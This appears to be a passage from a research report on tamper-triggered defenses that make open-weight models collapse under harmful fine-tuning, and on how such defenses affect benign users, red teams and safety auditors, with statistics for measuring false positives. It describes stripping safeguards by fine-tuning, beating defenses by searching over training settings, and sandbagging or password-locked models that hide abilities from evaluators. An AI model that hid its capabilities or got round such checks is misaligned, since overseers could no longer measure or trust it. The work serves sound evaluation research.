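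Using BeaverTails for both the defense and the scoring could also distort the measurement of harm. Wang and colleagues checked for this by having GPT-4o judge the responses too, and its scores for the attacked SEAM models were also low, between 0 and 2 per cent. But *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), which also uses BeaverTails for its attacks, warns that a harm classifier can flag a collapsed model's repetitive or broken text as harmful. Testers should therefore check that a degraded model's output is still fluent before concluding that the model has become dangerous.

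### When benign data resemble harmful data

Even data with no harmful content can push a model in a harmful direction. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, studied this in Llama-2-7B-chat. They computed the gradient of each ordinary training example over the first ten tokens of its answer, where a model usually either refuses or begins to help. They then compared it with the average gradients of ten harmful requests, paired once with harmful answers and once with safe ones:

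score = similarity to harmful answers − similarity to safe answers

After fine-tuning on the 100 highest-scoring Alpaca examples, the model fully complied with 66.5 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 13.0 per cent after training on 100 random examples. Many of the high-scoring examples were lists or mathematics. When He and colleagues rewrote the answers in random examples as lists, compliance rose to 55.5 per cent. They suggest that such data may teach the model to begin an answer with "1." when it would otherwise have refused.

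The average cosine similarity with the harmful gradient was only 0.05 for lists and 0.01 for GSM8K's maths problems, compared with about −0.04 for random examples. Similarity to harmful answers alone also predicted compliance poorly. The 100 Alpaca examples least similar to the harmful answers led to 53.1 per cent compliance, more than the 46.6 per cent from the most similar ones. A security team that measured only the overlap between its data and the proxy harmful data could therefore misjudge the risk.

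Later work suggests that gradients matter less. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that choosing benign examples with less gradient conflict reduced the attack success rate from 83.0 to 54.2 per cent in one setting. But even the 100 least conflicting examples left the rate above 52 per cent in every setting, so ordinary drift in the weights was enough to cause much of the damage. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) found that benign examples that closely resembled one another weakened safeguards about 16 per cent more than examples chosen for their similarity to harmful data.

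This last result might seem worrying for moderators, whose training answers may all be one of two words, but evidence from Cao and colleagues is more reassuring. They fine-tuned eight chat models on five benign datasets, and 84 of the 138 resulting versions complied with harmful requests at a rate at least ten percentage points higher than before. General instruction data caused nearly all of these increases. MedQA's medical exam questions never caused an increase that large, and GSM8K did so in only one of the eight models. Moderation resembles these narrow tasks more than general instruction-following, so it may also have little effect on refusals.

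Users can't reliably find the risky examples by reading their data. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), which traces a model's loss of safety to individual training documents, cites evidence that toxicity filters and AI judges often miss them. *DataShield* (2026) ranks examples by how far they shift the model's internal state toward compliance. This method doesn't require computing gradients, so a small team could run it.

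These studies measure how training weakens refusals in models without a self-destruction defense, so their results may not predict when legitimate fine-tuning would trigger such a defense. SEAM changes the model's gradients and uses Alpaca to define the benign direction, so an Alpaca list whose gradient aligns slightly with the harmful direction in an ordinary model may align with the benign direction in a SEAM model. For a malware or moderation dataset, the cosine similarities between its gradient and both of SEAM's gradients, measured on the defended model, would together indicate whether a small training step would help or hurt general ability. The SEAM paper doesn't report these similarities for any such dataset.

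### When the legitimate user wants what the attacker wants

Some legitimate users need a model that produces harmful text. A moderation classifier has to learn from realistic examples of harmful answers, and ordinary chat models refuse to write them. Red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses, need similar material.

Yin and colleagues solved this by removing the safeguards from chat models. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 300 harmful responses and used the resulting model to answer 18,109 unsafe questions. Other chat models rewrote these answers at four levels of severity, and human reviewers selected 273 to 502 good examples for each level. Yin and colleagues then fine-tuned more models on these examples to produce large numbers of harmful answers at each level.

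Replacing easy training examples with harder ones from these models raised the classifier's average score on three public tests from 82.1 to 84.1, and its accuracy on the team's own test from 75.9 to 79.2 per cent. But the models' fine-tuning was a standard attack, and Yin and colleagues cite earlier research on such attacks as their inspiration.

A defense that responds only to gradients cannot allow this project while stopping an attacker who does the same training. Two people who train the same released model with the same batches and settings get the same weights, apart from tiny rounding differences, whatever their reasons. Better proxy data or a more precise trigger can reduce false positives for someone who trains a classifier, but not for someone who trains a generator of harmful text. The same limit applies to a security team that trains a model to write exploits.

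Supporters of these defenses can reply that such users are few and that developers could give them special access, such as an undefended copy for verified teams. This is a good reply for moderation data, because one team can generate the examples and share them, as Yin and colleagues did. Most moderators then never need to train a harmful generator.

Teams can also get harmful text without retraining a defended model. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) built a moderation dataset by combining 8,338 existing harmful responses with new ones from an uncensored model, for a total of 14,064. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) similarly used an uncensored model based on Mistral-7B. The Qwen Team used a base model, Qwen2.5-72B, because it had not had the safety training that makes chat models refuse.

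These alternatives depend on the availability of capable undefended models, which attackers can use too. If self-destruction defenses became common enough to hinder attackers, red teams would increasingly rely on older models, whose harmful answers might not resemble those of newer ones.

Special access is a weaker solution for security work. Nobody has counted the teams that train models on exploits or phishing, but they could include security companies, universities and volunteers, and many would be too small to negotiate with a developer. Special access also makes it harder to release models publicly, as some of these teams do. Cisco released its Foundation-Sec models so that other defenders could build on them. If it had started from an undefended copy obtained through special access, publishing the result could have given attackers a capable model without the defense. The developer would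 probably have to forbid publication, and smaller security teams would lose a model they could have used.

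## Auditing a model that degrades when it is probed

A red team that trains a model to write harmful text wants to use the text, whereas a safety auditor may do much the same training to measure a dangerous capability. If a self-destruction defense ruins the model during training, the auditor gets a low score and could easily conclude that the model lacks the capability.

### Why auditors fine-tune

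When auditors question an open-weight model as released, its answers reflect its safeguards as well as its abilities, but misusers can remove those safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore concludes that assessing the worst-case risks of open-weight models requires analysing their potential harms under malicious fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning can also uncover abilities that a model hides or underperforms on. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point to related research on sandbagging and password-locked models. A sandbagging model scores below its true ability on a test, while researchers train a password-locked model to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. In either case, an auditor who only prompts the model may underestimate its abilities.

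### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned a near-final version of the larger model to estimate how dangerous someone determined to misuse it could make it. The researchers assumed this person had technical expertise and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They trained one version only to stop refusing requests, and others for biology or cybersecurity.

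The biology results show why testing the released model is not enough. On a set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored 0 because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20 per cent, but it remained below expert level at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

Fine-tuning did little to improve the model's cybersecurity performance. Scores on professional-level hacking challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and no version of the model completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. Other methods of drawing out ability added at most four percentage points. Because the fine-tuned model still worked, the researchers could examine why it failed. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and trouble using tools, rather than from gaps in hacking skill.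 A collapsed model would also have failed the challenges, but the researchers could not have learned this from its failures.

The researchers compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold, the level at which a model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the study and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the threshold even after this training.

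OpenAI acknowledges that it may not have brought out everything the model could do. It trained the model on a fairly small dataset, used simple tools, and did not try adding back the hazardous documents it had filtered out of the original training data. So even a developer with some of the best training methods in the industry could not rule out poor elicitation.

The same study suggests that future releases may need methods that prevent users from tuning a model toward certain tasks, and cites TAR and the self-destructing models of Henderson and colleagues. A developer could still do this kind of study by fine-tuning the model before adding such a defense, but an outside auditor with only the released weights could not.

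### What fine-tuning reveals that prompting misses

Che and colleagues measured how much an auditor gains by tampering with a model instead of only prompting it. They used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget hazardous biology, saved eight versions from each, and added a public TAR model, for a total of 65 models. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of attack that changed only the prompt and six that tampered with the model's weights or internal activity.

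The table shows selected results for the best version from each method. The first three columns of figures give accuracy on hazardous-biology questions, where guessing would score 25 per cent. The last two give general ability before any attack.

| Unlearning method | Before attack (%) | Best prompt attack (%) | Best tampering attack (%) | MMLU (%) | Conversation (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
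| None | 70 | 75 | 71 | 64 | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 61 | 7.6 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 59 | 7.1 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 52 | 1.3 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 54 | 1.2 |

An auditor who relied on prompts would have concluded that representation rerouting had removed nearly all the hazardous knowledge, but tampering restored accuracy to within five points of the original model's. None of the fine-tuning attacks took more than 16 steps. A single step raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

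Fine-tuning also gave a cautious estimate of how much knowledge prompt attacks could recover. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. When the AI Security Institute tried its own private prompt attacks, fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best of them on 60 models. An auditor can therefore use fine-tuning to account for prompt attacks that nobody has invented yet.

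A self-destruction defense could make this estimate unsafe. If fine-tuning triggers the defense and destroys an ability that a clever prompt would have brought out, the score after fine-tuning will be too low. Prompting cannot trigger the defense because it does not change the weights.

The results for gradient difference and TAR show that a damaged model is hard to assess. Both models could barely hold a conversation before any attack. Tampering still raised the gradient-difference model's accuracy to 67 per cent, so a model can lose its fluency and keep its hazardous knowledge. The TAR model reached only 36 per cent. It may have lost the knowledge, the attacks may have been too short, or the damage may have stopped it from using what it knew. Tamirisa and colleagues' much longer attacks on TAR also ended at about 35 per cent on average, which makes short attacks a less likely explanation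 but does not show which of the other two is right.

### Official evaluations in 2026

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated GLM-5.2 in July 2026 and judged that it had probably been the most capable open-weight model at its release. According to *CAISI's Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the centre ran the downloaded weights on its own servers but did not test any version without the built-in safeguards. CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound because they measure only how easily someone could misuse the model through prompting. Refusals probably did not lower the exploit-writing scores, since GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-development tasks in a separate check. In biology, however, the safeguard test measured whether the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct.

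Two weeks later, shortly before the planned release of Kimi K3's weights, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The assessment describes no fine-tuning, and the evaluators could run only a selection of tests because of how the model was hosted.

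Few developers have reported testing their open-weight models with adversarial fine-tuning before release. When Casper and colleagues published their survey in March 2026, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had done so. Thinking Machines Lab has since described a similar study of Inkling. A self-destruction defense would not have affected the official assessments of GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, as far as their published methods show. It would interfere with more demanding audits that use adversarial fine-tuning, which evaluators already do too rarely.

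### Three readings of a low score

A model may still score badly after an auditor fine-tunes it for a dangerous task. It may lack the ability and be unable to gain it with as much training as a misuser could afford. The auditor may have failed to elicit an ability the model has, perhaps because of too little data or the wrong learning rate. Or the defense may have destroyed the model during the run. Only the first explanation supports a finding that the model is safe.

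A calculation with invented figures shows how much the defense weakens the evidence. The auditor begins by thinking that the model is equally likely to have the ability or lack it. A model without the ability always scores low. If poor elicitation makes a capable model score low 30 per cent of the time, then after a low score:

probability that the ability is absent = 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 77 per cent

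If the defense makes a capable model score low 90 per cent of the time, the same calculation gives 53 per cent, so the auditor has learned almost nothing.

Measuring general ability before and after the run helps to distinguish between the explanations. The scores in the next table are also invented. Guessing would give 25 per cent on both tests.

| Pattern | General ability (%) | Target ability (%) | What it could mean |
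|---|---|---|---|
| Target rises, general ability holds | 60 → 59 | 30 → 65 | The model has the ability or can readily learn it |
| Neither changes much | 60 → 59 | 30 → 32 | The ability is absent, the elicitation was poor, or an anchoring defense blocked it |
| Both end near chance | 60 → 26 | 30 → 25 | A defense or unsuitable settings destroyed the model |
| Target rises, general ability falls | 60 → 47 | 30 → 41 | The model has some of the ability, and damage may be hiding more |
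| Both start and end near chance | 27 → 26 | 26 → 28 | The model was already damaged, or was never capable |

The audit result is clear only when the target ability rises and general ability holds, and that result is unfavorable. It doesn't show whether the ability was already present but hidden or was learned during the training run, but the distinction matters little if someone seeking to misuse the model could obtain similar training data.

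If neither score changes much, the auditor can rule out a general collapse but not poor elicitation. To check the elicitation, the auditor can run the same procedure on an undefended model that is known to have the ability but refuses to use it. If the procedure cannot bring out the ability there, its failure on the audited model is only weak evidence that the ability is missing.

If both scores end near chance, the target score is uninformative. The collapse also does not prove that the model has a defense. When Hossain and colleagues chose fine-tuning settings only to maximize harmful answers, the undefended Qwen3-8B fell from 59 to 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro.

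Partial damage is easier to mistake for a valid result. If an undefended copy would have reached 65 per cent on the target test after the same training, a report of 41 per cent understates the danger by 24 points. The auditor cannot correct the score by adding back the 13 points of lost general ability, because the defense may have damaged some subjects more than others.

A score far below chance is another warning sign. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) evaluated eleven models every 100 steps during 500-step attacks and defined safety as the share of hazardous-biology questions that a model got wrong. The TAR model's safety score was 0.917 over the course of the attacks, so it answered only about 8 per cent of the questions correctly. It also scored only 14 per cent on general tests. A model that simply didn't know the answers would score close to chance, so TAR was probably failing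 to give answers that the scoring program could read. *TamperTest* multiplies safety by general ability to keep broken models from ranking highly, and TAR came last on this combined measure.

### Interpretability and replication

Interpretability researchers study how a model works internally. Methods that only record a model's internal activity should be safe to use on a self-destruction model, but other experiments require training. A researcher might fine-tune a model to see what changes inside it as it stops refusing, or train a hidden behavior into it and check whether a detection method finds it. If the training triggered the defense, the researcher would be studying the model's collapse instead of the change they meant to make.

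Even if the model doesn't collapse, the results might not apply to other models. SEAM alters a model's gradients, so a study that uses them to trace behavior to particular training examples could reveal more about SEAM than about language models in general.

A self-destruction defense would also make results harder to replicate. Che and colleagues built all their unlearned models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and released 64 of them for others to study. If the starting model had contained such a defense, a second team using a slightly higher learning rate might have seen the model collapse where the first team saw hazardous knowledge return. The two teams would have had trouble telling whether the original finding was wrong or the defense had caused the different result.

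These losses would weaken one of the safety arguments for releasing weights. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, argues that open weights let researchers inspect models, stress-test them and find vulnerabilities. Casper and colleagues likewise credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model near the frontier. If a model had a self-destruction defense, researchers could still inspect it, but they could not rely on stress tests that involve training it.

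### Whether the auditor's failure predicts the misuser's

A supporter of self-destruction defenses could argue that the auditor's low score is still informative, because misusers download the same weights and face the same defense. If a skilled auditor cannot get a dangerous, working model out of those weights, a misuser may not manage it either. In that case, it makes no practical difference whether the ability is absent or just inaccessible.

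This is a good argument if the auditor tries at least as hard as misusers will. The gpt-oss study came close to that standard, because OpenAI used its most effective reinforcement-learning techniques and assumed a budget that few misusers would have. If a team like that attacked a defended model with many settings and always ended up with a broken model, that would be strong evidence that the defense works.

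Many audits will be much smaller. The joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI appeared a week after Kimi K3's release, whereas misusers have no deadline. Misusers also lose little when an attempt fails, since they can start again from the weights they downloaded. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5 per cent of reasonable training settings avoid the trap and that everyone picks settings at random. An auditor who makes five attempts has a 23 per cent chance of finding settings that work, while a misuser who makes 100 has a more than 99 per cent chance. At $50 per attempt, which is in line with the tens of dollars that Casper and colleagues suggest for an attack, the misuser's 100 attempts would cost $5,000.

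Hossain and colleagues bypassed SDD on two models by searching through 40 combinations of settings. An auditor who tried only a few combinations might have missed the ones that worked. Longer training may also weaken a defense. Only one misuser has to succeed, because that person can post the resulting model for everyone else to download.

Small audits could also reward weak defenses. Casper and colleagues warn that the lack of common tampering tests gives developers an incentive to game evaluations with superficial safeguards. A defense that collapses the model only at the settings auditors normally use would do well in a small audit but provide little protection against a misuser willing to try unusual ones.

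The argument also does not help an auditor who suspects that a model is hiding an ability. If the model collapses during fine-tuning, the auditor learns that one way of eliciting the ability failed, but not what the intact model would do if given the right prompt.

### What an auditor should request

An auditor should first ask whether the model contains a tamper-triggered defense. If it does, the developer should explain how the method works, what kinds of proxy harmful data it used and which training settings it tested. Without this information, the auditor may mistake a collapse for an ordinary training failure. Developers who worry that disclosure would help attackers can share the details in confidence, though an attacker could discover the defense with a few inexpensive training runs anyway.

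The most valuable thing an auditor can request is an undefended checkpoint, meaning the weights from just before the developer added the defense. The auditor can then run the same fine-tuning on both models. If the target ability rises in the undefended model while the defended one collapses, the ability is within reach and safety depends on the defense. If the ability stays low in both and the undefended model still works, the defense did not cause the low score. Either the model lacks the ability or the auditor failed to elicit it. The undefended result also estimates how dangerous the model would become if someone defeated the defense. A developer who fears a leak could run the auditor's training on its own computers, though the two sides would still have to agree on vetting and legal protection.

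The auditor should also ask for the developer's degradation curves, which plot general and target ability against the number of training steps. They should cover harmful and harmless data, several learning rates, and both LoRA and full-parameter training, with matched runs for comparison. The curves would show how many steps the auditor can train the model for before the damage begins.

*TamperTest* provides a starting point, but its measurements are too coarse for this purpose. Dahlgren and Muhamed used 100 questions per test, so the margin of error on a single test can be about ten points either way, and some of the temporary recoveries they report may be noise. They also tested every 100 steps, which could miss the start of a collapse. Wang and colleagues' main attacks on SEAM lasted 250 steps, so this schedule would give only two measurements between the start and the end. Developers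 should test more often, use more questions and repeat each run, and the auditor should reproduce at least one curve independently.

If the developer refuses all of these requests and the model collapses during the audit, the auditor should report the result as inconclusive and state the settings and budget used.

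## How to measure false positives before release

A legitimate user can rarely show that a defense ruined a training run, so the developer has to look for such failures before release, while an undefended copy of the model is still available. A good starting point is the trainability condition that Rosati and colleagues give in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*:

lowest g(M*, D_ok) after t₁ steps ≈ lowest g(M, D_ok) after t₂ steps, with |t₁ − t₂| ≤ ε

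Here M* is the defended model, M is the undefended one, D_ok is any harmless dataset, and g measures performance on that dataset. The formula takes the minimum of g, so g must be something like a loss, where lower is better. The defended model must become about as good at a harmless task as the undefended one, and the numbers of training steps they need may differ by at most a small tolerance, ε.

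Rosati and colleagues call this condition optional. Their stability condition requires the defended model to match the original on general tests before anyone fine-tunes it. A model could meet both conditions and still lose its other abilities while learning a harmless task. The formula also doesn't define how close "≈" has to be, and it covers only harmless data, which leaves out a security team's malware samples.

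Their own demonstration shows why checking stability alone is not enough. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat to refuse harmful questions and to give harmful answers a low probability. Its loss on ordinary web text stayed stable, so it would have passed a stability check, but it could no longer learn to turn sentences about video games into structured records. Harmful training also reduced its output to strings of disconnected words, so they had unintentionally built a self-destruction defense.

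### Count runs, not questions

The unit of measurement should be one fine-tuning run, with one dataset, one group of settings and one random seed. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. Testing the resulting model on 1,000 questions measures the outcome of that run precisely, but still counts as only one run.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a paper for NIST, the US standards agency, similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which is more uncertain. A developer who promises that users will lose nothing is also making a claim about a wider population, all the runs that users will attempt. The tested runs therefore have to represent that population, and the error bars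 have to reflect how many runs were tested.

### Pair each run with an undefended one

Each fine-tuning run on the defended model needs a matched run on an undefended version, with the same data, settings and seed. The developer should say which undefended version it used, since ordinary safety training can also change how well a model learns.

The developer should give both models the same test questions and keep each model's result for every question. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, explain that comparing results question by question cancels out the effect of some questions being harder than others, which usually makes the comparison more precise. For example, in the tests by Yi and colleagues, the CTRAP version of Qwen2-7B scored three points lower than the ordinary version on 1,000 maths questions. If the two scores are treated as independent,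 that gap has a margin of error of 4.3 points. But suppose the two versions had the same result on 910 questions, only the ordinary version was right on 60, and only the CTRAP version was right on 30. The margin of error would then be 1.9 points, and the choice of questions could not easily explain the gap. The CTRAP paper gives only the totals, so a reader can't tell which margin is closer to the truth.

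### Measure the noise before setting the margin

Using the same seed for both models does not remove the randomness of training. The two models start from different weights, so the same random choices can affect them differently.

This noise can be larger than the damage a developer is looking for. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used LoRA to train an undefended model to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in their seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 per cent. If a developer had treated one of these runs as the defended model's and another as its matched run, a two-point margin would have produced a false positive in two of the six possible pairings. The training noise was about twice the sampling error that papers usually report.

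Three runs are too few to measure noise well, but other evidence is similar. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports results for standard language tasks across five seeds. On three of the most variable tasks, accuracy had a standard deviation of roughly 3.5 to 4.3 points (a variance of 12 to 18). No seed was consistently better than the others.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a formula for the number of seeds needed on each side of a comparison:

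n ≈ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ ÷ Δ)²

Suppose the standard deviation between seeds is 4.4 points, and the test should have a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 90 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a five-point loss then takes about 17 seeds for each model, and detecting a two-point loss takes about 102. Few developers will train that many on every task. They should first train the undefended model on several seeds to measure the noise, then choose tasks where it is low or accept that they can detect only larger losses.

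A collapse is much easier to detect than partial damage. The strongest attacks on SEAM cut general ability by about 25 points, far more than scores varied between seeds in the Greek experiment. A developer can therefore count collapses from single runs and measure partial damage by averaging over several seeds. The developer should still publish the individual results, because a defense might ruin one run in ten and leave the average almost unchanged.

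Developers have to fix the margin before anyone sees the results. In the nine benign comparisons that Yi and colleagues published, a margin of one point gives two false positives, two points gives one, and three points gives none. A developer who chose the margin afterwards could report almost any of these rates.

The right margin also depends on how the model will be used. Hossain and colleagues let an attack reduce general ability by up to a tenth, since an attacker might accept a slightly weaker model. A model that scores 45 per cent could then lose up to 4.5 points, and a hospital might find that loss unacceptable on a test of drug doses.

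### Score the new task and general ability

The developer should score the model before and after every run, both on the task the run was meant to teach and on several other abilities. Scores from both points are needed to separate damage the defense had already done at release from damage it did during the run.

A single general test can't rule out false positives. Hossain and colleagues found that when tampering lowered a model's MMLU-Pro score by at least a tenth, its scores for instruction-following, conversation, mathematics and coding fell by as much in 79 to 89 per cent of cases. This supports using MMLU-Pro to detect widespread damage, but it doesn't show how often the other scores fall while MMLU-Pro holds steady. A search for false positives that relied on MMLU-Pro alone would miss those cases.

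The developer should also record how often the model fails to answer in the requested format, because a user can often fix a formatting problem with a little more training, while lost knowledge is harder to restore. In the Greek experiment, the low-scoring run omitted the requested answer line 41 per cent of the time, compared with 10 and 3 per cent for the other two runs.

### Choose tasks at graded distances from the proxy data

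Most published benign tests use tasks that have little in common with the proxy harmful data. A better test would use a series of tasks that increasingly resemble those data. The table shows one possible series for a defense like SEAM, whose harmful examples are malicious questions with compliant answers.

| Distance from the proxy data | Example of legitimate training | What a failure would suggest |
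|---|---|---|
| Very far | Film reviews, school maths | Almost any training can set off the defense |
| Far | Ordinary questions and answers | The question-and-answer format matters |
| Medium | Harmless questions that sound dangerous | Alarming words matter |
| Near | Overdose guidelines, threat reports | The subject matters |
| Very near | Labelling harmful answers | Harmful text matters even as input |
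| Overlapping | Writing harmful answers for a red team | The defense works as designed, at a legitimate user's expense |

These labels are only guesses about what the defense will respond to. Before training, the developer should measure how closely each dataset's gradient on the defended model matches the gradients of the harmful and benign proxy data. If the gradient of a dataset in the "far" row closely matches that of the harmful data, the dataset's label may be wrong.

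The tasks also have to require learning. Rosati and colleagues recommend tasks on which a model does badly before training, so that a failure to learn is visible. In their video-game task, the untrained model scored 0.1 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, where 1 is a perfect match. Each row of the table should contain several such datasets. Ideally, people outside the defense team would choose them and keep them private until the defense is final, because a developer who adjusts the defense until it passes known tasks learns little about how it affects other tasks.

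### Vary the settings over the range people use

The developer should vary the learning rate, the number of steps, and the choice between LoRA and full-parameter training. Rosati and colleagues advise starting attack simulations with a learning rate too low to teach the model anything and raising it until training damages the model's general ability. The same approach works for benign runs. The developer can stop when a setting also ruins the undefended model, because damage at that setting can't be attributed to the defense.

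The published benign tests cover only a small part of this range. Kirouane and Petrocheilos, who were building models for release, used LoRA at the same rank as the CTRAP tests but at twenty times the learning rate, 0.0002. The real difference is probably larger, because LoRA multiplies its added matrices by a scaling factor, usually a setting called alpha divided by the rank. By that convention, the factor was 0.125 in the CTRAP tests and 2 in the Greek project. A developer who reported only the learning rate would leave out this sixteenfold difference.

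Randomly sampling the fine-tuning settings that people use gives an estimate of how often legitimate runs fail. An automated search, like the 40 trials that Hossain and colleagues ran for each attack, can look for the worst case instead. To find false positives, the search would maximize the gap in general ability between the undefended and defended models. Its results cannot give a failure rate, because the search is designed to find bad settings.

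A modest study might use five datasets from each of the six rows and ten randomly chosen settings for each dataset. That makes 300 comparisons, or 600 runs including the matched runs. If each run on a small model costs $50, the study would cost $30,000, plus another $30,000 for each additional seed. A model with hundreds of billions of parameters would cost far more.

### Work out how many runs are enough

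If the true false-positive rate is p, the chance of seeing no false positives in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

None of the nine benign CTRAP runs collapsed on its target task. Even if the runs were independent, the upper limit on the collapse rate would be 28 per cent, so more than one in four legitimate runs could still collapse. If the three-point loss on Qwen2-7B counts as a false positive, the upper limit on the false-positive rate is 43 per cent.

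| To show that the rate is below | Runs needed with no false positives | Runs needed with one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 29 | 46 |
| 5 per cent | 59 | 93 |
| 1 per cent | 299 | 473 |

Each of these runs also needs its matched run. The numbers are most useful for collapse, because if the margin were only a few points, training noise alone would produce some "false positives" in a sample of 299. For partial damage, the developer can compare pairs of undefended runs with different seeds and see how often they differ by more than the margin. If 6 per cent of defended runs and 5 per cent of undefended runs fall short, the defense probably accounts for only about one percentage point.

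Standard error bars can be badly misleading here. The usual formula, based on the central limit theorem, gives the standard error of a rate as √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). If none of nine runs fails, the estimated p is zero and so is the standard error, which implies that there is no uncertainty about the failure rate. Bowyer and colleagues tested this formula on simulated data and found that, with 100 data points, its 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 per cent of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. For nine clean runs, the two-sided versions of these put the upper limit at about 30 and 31 per cent. The older Clopper–Pearson interval gives 34 per cent, and its one-sided version gives the 28 per cent above. Bowyer and colleagues consider it too cautious for general use, but caution is reasonable when the claim is that a defense is harmless.

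### Discount runs that resemble each other

These calculations assume that each run provides new information, but runs on related tasks often don't. If fine-tuning on one hospital's toxicology notes is safe, fine-tuning on a second hospital's notes probably is too, because both push the weights in similar directions. Ten runs on the same notes with different seeds reveal even less about other datasets.

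The nine CTRAP runs have this problem. They cover the same three tasks on three models, and each model has its own version of the trap. Only three of the runs are relevant to someone who plans to download one of the models, and the upper limit for three runs is 63 per cent.

A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of runs per dataset and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With an assumed correlation of 0.5, the 300 comparisons on 30 datasets in the study are equivalent to about 55 independent ones. If all of them were clean, the upper limit would be roughly 5 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

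A study with no false positives cannot measure the correlation, because every outcome is the same. The cautious choice is to count only the 30 datasets, which gives a limit of 9.5 per cent. Bowyer and colleagues found that when test questions came in related groups, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups gave reliable intervals at every sample size they tried. To support a claim that the false positive rate is below 1 per cent, it is therefore better to spend money on more datasets than on more runs with the same ones.

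If some runs fail, a mixed model can help explain the pattern. Keller and colleagues recommend this statistical method for separating differences between test questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of their work, describes two tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83 per cent. On one, the models were more consistent on each question but varied more from question to question, and the other task showed the reverse. Two defenses could differ in the same way. With one, fine-tuning might fail every time on a few datasets, while with the other, it might fail on any dataset if the seed is unlucky. A user of the second could try again with a different seed, but some users of the first could never train the model successfully.

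### Track the whole run

Scores taken only at the end of training don't show when the damage began. To find out, a developer could adapt *TamperTest*, which Dahlgren and Muhamed designed for attacks. It combines its repeated measurements of safety and general ability into one number, the tamper resistance integral:

TRI = ∫ safety(t) × ability(t) dt

Dahlgren and Muhamed argue that a model that withstands 400 steps is much more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end in the same state. Timing also matters to legitimate users, because if a defended model keeps its general ability for the first 400 steps of a medical fine-tuning run, a hospital may be able to stop at step 300 with a useful model.

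The integral itself would be misleading for benign runs. Wrong answers about hazardous biology raise the safety score, so a medical model would gain points by losing biology knowledge. A better measure would be the average shortfall compared with the matched run:

average shortfall = average over the run of (undefended ability − defended ability)

The developer would calculate this separately for the new task and for general ability. They would count any step where the defended model is ahead as zero, so that an early lead could not cancel out a later collapse.

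Much of the adaptation only requires editing a configuration file. A user can add a dataset to *TamperTest* by naming it there, and can also change the learning rate, the testing schedule and the number of questions. One of *TamperTest*'s built-in attacks trains on harmless data and then switches to hazardous text. With different data, it could imitate a medical team that trains a model on general clinical notes and then on toxicology.

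The developer would also have to test more often than every 100 steps and add LoRA, since all the published attacks used full-parameter training. Dahlgren and Muhamed report that their scores stay stable when the attack changes, but they varied only the data and the batch size. They used a single learning rate, 0.00002, and with a self-destruction defense the learning rate may determine whether training destroys the model.

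### Report a curve as well as a rate

The main result should be the kind of degradation curves an auditor needs, plotted separately for each distance from the proxy data. A user could then find the curves for the distance closest to that of their own data and see which settings are safe.

Regulators and buyers will also want a single rate, which depends heavily on who uses the model. The figures in this example are invented.

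| Type of run | Number of runs | False-positive rate | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the proxy data | 95,000 | 0.1 per cent | 95 |
| Near | 4,000 | 5 per cent | 200 |
| Overlapping | 1,000 | 60 per cent | 600 |
| All | 100,000 | 0.9 per cent | 895 |

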